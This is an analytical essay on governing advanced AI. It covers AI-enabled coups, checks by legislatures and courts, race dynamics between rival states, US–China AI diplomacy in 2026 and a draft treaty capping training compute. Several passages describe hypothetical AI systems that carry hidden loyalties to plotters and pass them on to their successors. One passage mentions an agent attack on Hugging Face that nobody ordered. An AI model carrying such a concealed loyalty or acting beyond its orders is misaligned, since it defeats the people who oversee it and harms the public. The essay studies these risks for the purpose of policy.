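Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out decisions, and these people sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard, even in established democracies. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

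The fewer people a plotter needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse to help. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the plotter needs 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and he needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their choices are not independent, but a plotter still benefits from needing fewer of them.

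AI could replace human officials in ways that make a coup easier. The head of a government or company could build a workforce of AI systems that obey only him and carry out orders that people would have questioned. An insider could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help him. If that system then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

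In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson discussed three ways to seize power. Plotters could turn a country's armed forces against its government, which becomes easier once AI controls the weapons. A private group could build its own army. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

Inspectors have the best chance of noticing a private army, because robots and drones require factories and supply chains. A military coup might give no visible warning if the AI's loyalty to the plotters is hidden in its software. When an elected leader uses AI to gain power, each step, such as replacing a department's staff with AI or widening a surveillance programme, may be lawful and even popular, so an audit of the software would find nothing wrong.

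Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

One way to apply such rules is to train AI officials to refuse illegal orders, as human officials might. Whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, so someone outside the chain of command has to inspect the training too. To address concerns about teaching AI to disobey, developers could train it to refuse to help with a coup but forbid it from acting against its commander. Refusing leaves the decision with people, whereas an AI that acted against its commander would be judging for itself who should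 rule.

Sharing powerful AI systems widely makes it harder to keep them away from terrorists. A compromise would give the legislature, the courts and licensed auditors access, but not the public. This would prevent the executive from having a monopoly on the systems. Buying from several providers helps only if their products are built on different models, because a hidden loyalty in a shared model could carry over to every product built on it.

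All this is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and armies may be slow to hand control of their weapons to AI. Slow adoption would give legislators time to require human officers in the roles where refusing an order matters most. A reader's comment on a summary of *AI-enabled coups* gives people who fear AI more than they fear politicians a reason to care about such coups. A plotter has to trust his AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time, so his coup would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take over for itself.

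### Legislators and judges

Someone outside the executive branch has to enforce these safeguards. In the United States, this is partly the job of Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

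Congressional scrutiny varies with election results, because legislators have less reason to investigate a president of their own party. Members of the winning party also disagree about how to organise it, and some incoming chairs lobbied against a special committee on AI, which would take work away from their own committees. A permanent oversight office with technical staff and guaranteed access to government AI projects would depend less on who won the last election.

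Courts are less partisan, but they can't act until someone brings a case. They can then force a company to produce evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, and his lawsuit gives him another way to get the records. Courts can also restrain presidents. A December 2025 executive order told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws they considered onerous. By June 2026, the administration's wider effort to override those laws had stalled in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

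### Secrecy, expertise, lobbying and executive control

Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed account of a security flaw can help the next attacker. But California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public-records law entirely, so outsiders can't tell whether the state acted on them. Whistleblower protection is the best available remedy, because it works even when the company and the officials would both prefer silence. California's experts want to extend it to contractors and former employees. The protection would work better alongside a rule requiring officials to publish each report after a fixed period, with the dangerous details removed.

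Regulators also depend on the companies for expertise, because most of the people who best understand frontier models work there. Outside evaluators need the companies' permission to do their jobs. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing power.

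Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI system, but the results suggest that auditors behave better when the company they inspect can't replace them.

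Lobbying can weaken a law before it takes effect. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed the requirement to overcome opposition. California also benefits financially from the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI-related investment in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that it can still act against a company it profits from, but legislators who depend on that revenue may hesitate to vote for a shutdown power.

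The best protection is to have several legislatures that can each pass their own rules. A company that defeats a bill in California then still faces lawmakers in New York, Illinois and the European Union. The federal draft of June 2026 would have given up much of this protection in return for stronger national rules. It would have required audits every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. A national minimum that states could exceed would keep the audits without relying on Congress alone.

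Oversight is hardest when the executive controls the AI, because the officials who enforce the law may work for the person breaking it. Buying AI from several providers makes it harder for a president to take over every system at once, but he could still pressure every provider. The legislature therefore needs inspectors he can't dismiss, with clearance to examine military systems and the right to report their findings directly to the courts.

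## Why do rival states and companies find it hard to slow down together?

Inspectors and courts can hold back AI developers in their own country, but not those abroad. A government that makes its companies spend another six months on safety tests may give a foreign rival six months to catch up. Companies in the same country also worry about falling behind one another, but their government can impose a rule on all of them, while rival states have no authority above them that can do the same.

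### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

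A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", the loss it feels when somebody else wins. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and that success is worth 1 − e to the loser. The trailing team will therefore overtake when

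s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, when s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level s equal to its lead Δ divided by the enmity e between the teams, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. The trailing team never overtakes in either case, but the leader still reduces safety because it could be overtaken.

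With the same numbers, both teams would gain from an agreement, but it might not last. At e = 0.5, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2. If both kept a promise of total safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the trailing team could break its promise and win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. A leader that foresees this has little reason to keep its own promise. Removing the temptation would require a penalty of at least 0.3 for the trailing team, and somebody who could detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

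Political scientists call a similar problem the security dilemma. One state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less secure. Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, but only if the parties are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and can observe what the others do. A government that thinks the first superintelligence will settle everything does not expect a later chance to punish a rival for cheating.

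### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk before anyone knows who will lead or by how much. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and recklessness gains little. If it is small, a careless team can easily beat a more skilful one. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

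| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about their own or anyone else's position. Once every team knows where the others stand, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks. Private knowledge is therefore safer than open knowledge when enmity is high, but open knowledge can be safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, as in the last row.

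Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

AI companies publish test scores, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead. Hiding the scores might make the race less intense, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. Their result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't count against every kind of openness. A company can warn others about a safety failure without revealing how close it is to its next model.

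### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the teams in their model, real teams have only a vague idea of one another's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions step by step. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, readers proposed adding a government regulator to the model and considered whether safety might help a team succeed. An AI that ignores its instructions is a poor product, so developers have commercial reasons to take some precautions, but these reasons are weaker for dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

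Real competitors can also spend money to increase their lead, steal a rival's work or attack its laboratories, and a company that finishes second can still earn a great deal. The model also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that this attitude has a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

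The model is therefore more useful for working out whether a policy would make the leader more or less careful, and its percentages are not forecasts. Anything that makes a close rival's victory less frightening lets the leader be more careful.

A government can help competing companies slow down by imposing the same precautions on all of them. They may need that help even if they agree with one another, because competition law often forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. But the race between states makes governments reluctant to intervene. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

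### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it has built. In Washington, supporters of a race tend to assume that the United States would win it, which makes the risk of losing easy to overlook.

A race could make war more likely even if neither side wanted to fight. Armies would adopt military AI faster and have less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. States might also fear that AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that no missile could penetrate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But fear of a disarming strike may still be enough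 to make a government quick to fire first.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse. They think developers can build AGI faster by ignoring safety, and a race takes time and researchers away from the alignment problem. The race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder and gives the two countries less opportunity to cooperate on safety research.

Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40%. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most have no prospect of leading the race today, but several of the 72 dismissed safety concerns.

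### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of an American lead make the serious argument that if China reached superintelligence first, its government might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, at home and perhaps everywhere else. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he had gone further, saying that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

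Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues discuss at length, gave a version of the argument that takes safety seriously. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can take time to solve the alignment problem, but a country in a close race can't. He wanted the United States to build a strong lead, then use it to set up an international safety regime.

The race model supports him up to a point, since the leader's safety level, Δ/e, rises with its lead, Δ. But it falls as enmity, e, rises, and measures that extend the lead may make the rival more hostile. Suppose that restrictions on chip sales increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The safety level would stay at 0.4.

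Even if the United States leads China in AI, several American companies may be closely matched. Each may then feel that it has no time to spare, however far behind the Chinese companies are. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to restrain all the American companies.

Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for other reasons. It depends on China not starting a preventive war while the United States pulls ahead, and on an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly could also give a would-be dictator in the United States the same power that Aschenbrenner feared China would gain.

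These objections weaken the plan, but they don't show that falling behind would be safe. A democracy that stopped alone would still depend on the good sense of whoever carried on. The argument for staying ahead is therefore strongest when no agreement is available. It is a weaker reason not to seek one, because a leader has the most to offer in negotiations while it is still ahead.

### Is China racing?

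All this depends partly on whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They see less secrecy and less control over technology than during the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance. Technology companies did much of the lobbying, and they benefit if the government believes regulation would help China.

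The American government also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race for survival. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public behaviour is limited evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that wanted to win by surprise would not announce it. China could also reach superintelligence without aiming for it, by developing ordinary commercial AI as fast as possible. Rendall and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn that talk of a race can create one. If Beijing concludes that Washington is seeking permanent dominance, it has good reason to start racing, whatever it intended before.

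### How the Baruch Plan failed

The United States tried to prevent a nuclear arms race less than a year after Hiroshima. In March 1946, a report named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, largely shaped the idea. Any country running its own plant of this kind would be in violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the plant was for.

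President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then set up controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The talks ended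 without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether either government was ready to accept a plan that the other could also accept. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, he would have had to stop that work and open his country to inspectors while the Americans temporarily kept their bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm first and trust a closed police state to do the same.

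An AI agreement would raise the same question of who gives something up first. If everyone stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, so China would have reason to see the agreement as a way to keep it in second place. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected to catch up, and China may expect to now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can, according to VOA. The United States and China can both veto action by the UN Security Council, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking a promise. Both would also hesitate to let foreign inspectors into laboratories that hold commercial and military secrets.

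Dasdan thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were because civilian and military AI use the same technology, more people can enter the field, and the economic benefits of continuing to develop it are enormous. As evidence, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But two armies already fighting each other are a poor guide to what states at peace might agree on. His article is also a preliminary working paper, and its claim that AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons depends on an index he devised.

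One difference between AI and nuclear weapons favours an AI agreement. A bomb in storage doesn't act against its owner, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as well as its enemies. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect states to share safety methods even while they compete. During the Cold War, neither side gained if somebody stole or misused the other's bombs, so the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

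### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started to act on this shared interest. After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about serious incidents. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

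Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel of this kind, both governments would first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The Medicare breach shows that delays can start with the company, since OpenAI took almost three months to warn a friendly government.

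Triolo thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold would miss early warnings, but a low one could force each government to reveal weaknesses the other might exploit.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods seems a sensible place to start, because it could make both countries' models safer without showing either side how far ahead the other is, as long as they keep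 their scores private.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and one from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

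Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a major military action, or whether an officer who approves a machine's advice within seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, welcomed the understanding but warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. Xi and President Biden had affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but better-documented commitment.

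Military contacts between the United States and China show how fragile such arrangements are. The two countries signed an agreement in 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China called off meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A 20-month gap in talks about AI could span several generations of models, and would probably come when the risk of a misunderstanding was highest.

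Relations between the United States and China are improving for now. Their militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November and safety at sea in Shanghai two weeks later. In Shenzhen, the two countries' leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But a separate military memorandum to prevent accidents has progressed slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. It was still unfinished in early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

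McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump's position supports this reading, since he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. That position is compatible with a hotline but not with a joint limit on development.

### What the United Nations can add

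Most countries have no part in the talks between the United States and China, though a disaster would affect them too. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts is to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Both could help governments agree on the facts, as the UN's climate panel has done. However, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body can order a state or a company to do anything. Both also deal only with non-military AI, while the competition that most worries Washington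 and Beijing is partly military.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that companies and campaigners take part in many international forums on AI, but that states keep the final say and mostly make commitments that are not legally binding. Hundreds of guides and sets of principles exist, but there is no comprehensive global framework to put them into practice.

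On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX quoted him asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing governments to act.

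According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit's organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Many countries would need help to use them, because poor countries have six teams that can respond to AI incidents, compared with about 500 in rich countries. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, which may be worthwhile but doesn't slow the leading developers.

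| Step | What it promises or requests | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | Meet again by November, as a political promise |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Direct contact about serious incidents | No public threshold or duty to report |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models | Nothing; he described what he expected |
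| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing in writing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yearly assessment and discussion | The panel must report; governments need not act |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | A framework for managing AI risks | Nothing; it was a request to governments |

A proposal from France would put more pressure on developers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Countries that do not build frontier AI could impose this condition without permission from the United States or China. Its effect would depend on how many customers a company would lose by refusing, and on whether the principles were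 strict enough to make it reluctant to accept.

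## What would an international agreement to limit AI development contain?

No joint step that governments took in 2026 limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The fullest public draft of a treaty that would do so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles and explained the reasons for each. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, and they describe the numbers in it as best guesses.

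The draft treaty would ban building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments could not reasonably wait for proof of that ability, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains AI above the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took a similar approach in 1946 to plants that make material for nuclear bombs.

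### Two governments in charge

Any state could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would set policy and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep records, coordinate inspections and update definitions as AI changes. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

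Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can act quickly. They start with the United States and China because no limit could work without them. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by only these two countries. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, under a separate arrangement like the one it already has for its nuclear sites.

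Requiring consensus gives China and the United States a veto each, and Baruch and Gromyko were divided over vetoes in 1946. A member that suspects a secret project can request a short-notice inspection, but the Council must approve it unanimously. On a plain reading, either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both governments keep using their own spies and satellites, and lets any member act against a violator without the Council's permission.

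### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
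| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models, since nobody could recall those the public has downloaded. They would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and setting it too high could be fatal.

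The limits on chips follow from the limits on training. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a training run large enough to require monitoring, but a banned run would be impractical.

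Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. This is meant to lengthen breakout time, the time a cheating party needs to reach a forbidden capability. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues thought this would prevent too many safe uses.

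### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms could make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three every year. The upper limit, above which training is banned, is 100 times the lower one, below which training needs no permission. At the estimated rate, a training run under the lower limit would match the ability of today's banned runs after a little over four years. Some advances are faster than this average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven on its own.

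The draft bans or controls research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, remains unrestricted. Without the restrictions, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. But the two kinds of research will be hard to separate, because a method invented for one application may also improve a general-purpose system.

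American law has a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

Part of the draft may already be out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving much faster progress. If he is right, inspectors would also have to monitor what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues expected this to be more invasive than monitoring training, and warned that it might become impossible as models improve.

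### Countries that refuse or leave

Members could buy AI chips from one another, while non-members normally could not buy chips or the machines that make them. This would give countries a practical reason to join, since few firms can supply either. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine. China is developing its own supply chain, which is another reason the treaty needs China as a member.

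If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could use its veto to block a finding against itself.

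This frankly answers Yudkowsky's question to Critch about what violence he would inflict on countries that refused. But force may not work against the most dangerous holdouts. Scher and colleagues cite precedents that include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed country such as Russia, the coalition would probably have to rely on withholding chips, which works only while dangerous AI requires many chips.

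A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. A government set on building superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but either country could also be tempted to use them in a crisis unrelated to AI.

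### How long to wait

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers have had many years of success and agree on which methods work. They add that governments should first have strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. The articles include none of these conditions and leave any amendment to the Council. Either government could therefore keep the limits forever, whatever the researchers discovered, and this would be a different kind of lock-in from the one the treaty is meant to prevent.

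Waiting could also delay medical progress. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Under the treaty, existing models and specialised medical AI would still bring some of these benefits, but perhaps much more slowly.

Delaying advanced AI could lower the risk of human extinction, but people would die in the meantime whom the AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, it would save 20 million people a year, or 0.25% of a world population of eight billion. By this rough calculation, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, and a 20-year halt would have to lower it by more than 5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore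 accept a 20-year halt if it would more than halve the risk, but someone who puts it at 2% should not, since even removing the risk entirely would not be enough. These figures count only people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Governments would need intrusive powers to enforce the research ban. Officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. An authoritarian government might use the ban as an excuse to take these powers.

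Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects a company to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but it does not help a researcher whose government misuses the new powers in the meantime. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and Scher and colleagues recommend narrow powers and transparency. However, the draft provides no independent court where a researcher could challenge a ban. A democracy could add one in the law that put the treaty into effect, whereas people in a dictatorship would have to rely on foreign governments to object.

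### Proposals that forbid less

Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with far less than the full treaty. In the first stage of a possible path to it, the United States and China would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires no inspections. But it covers only what people decide to do with AI, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had ordered.

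Governments could also forbid particular capabilities. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on every country to halt work on the most dangerous ones, especially AI that improves itself. He also called for compulsory licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A country could exclude these companies from its own market without waiting for the United States or China.

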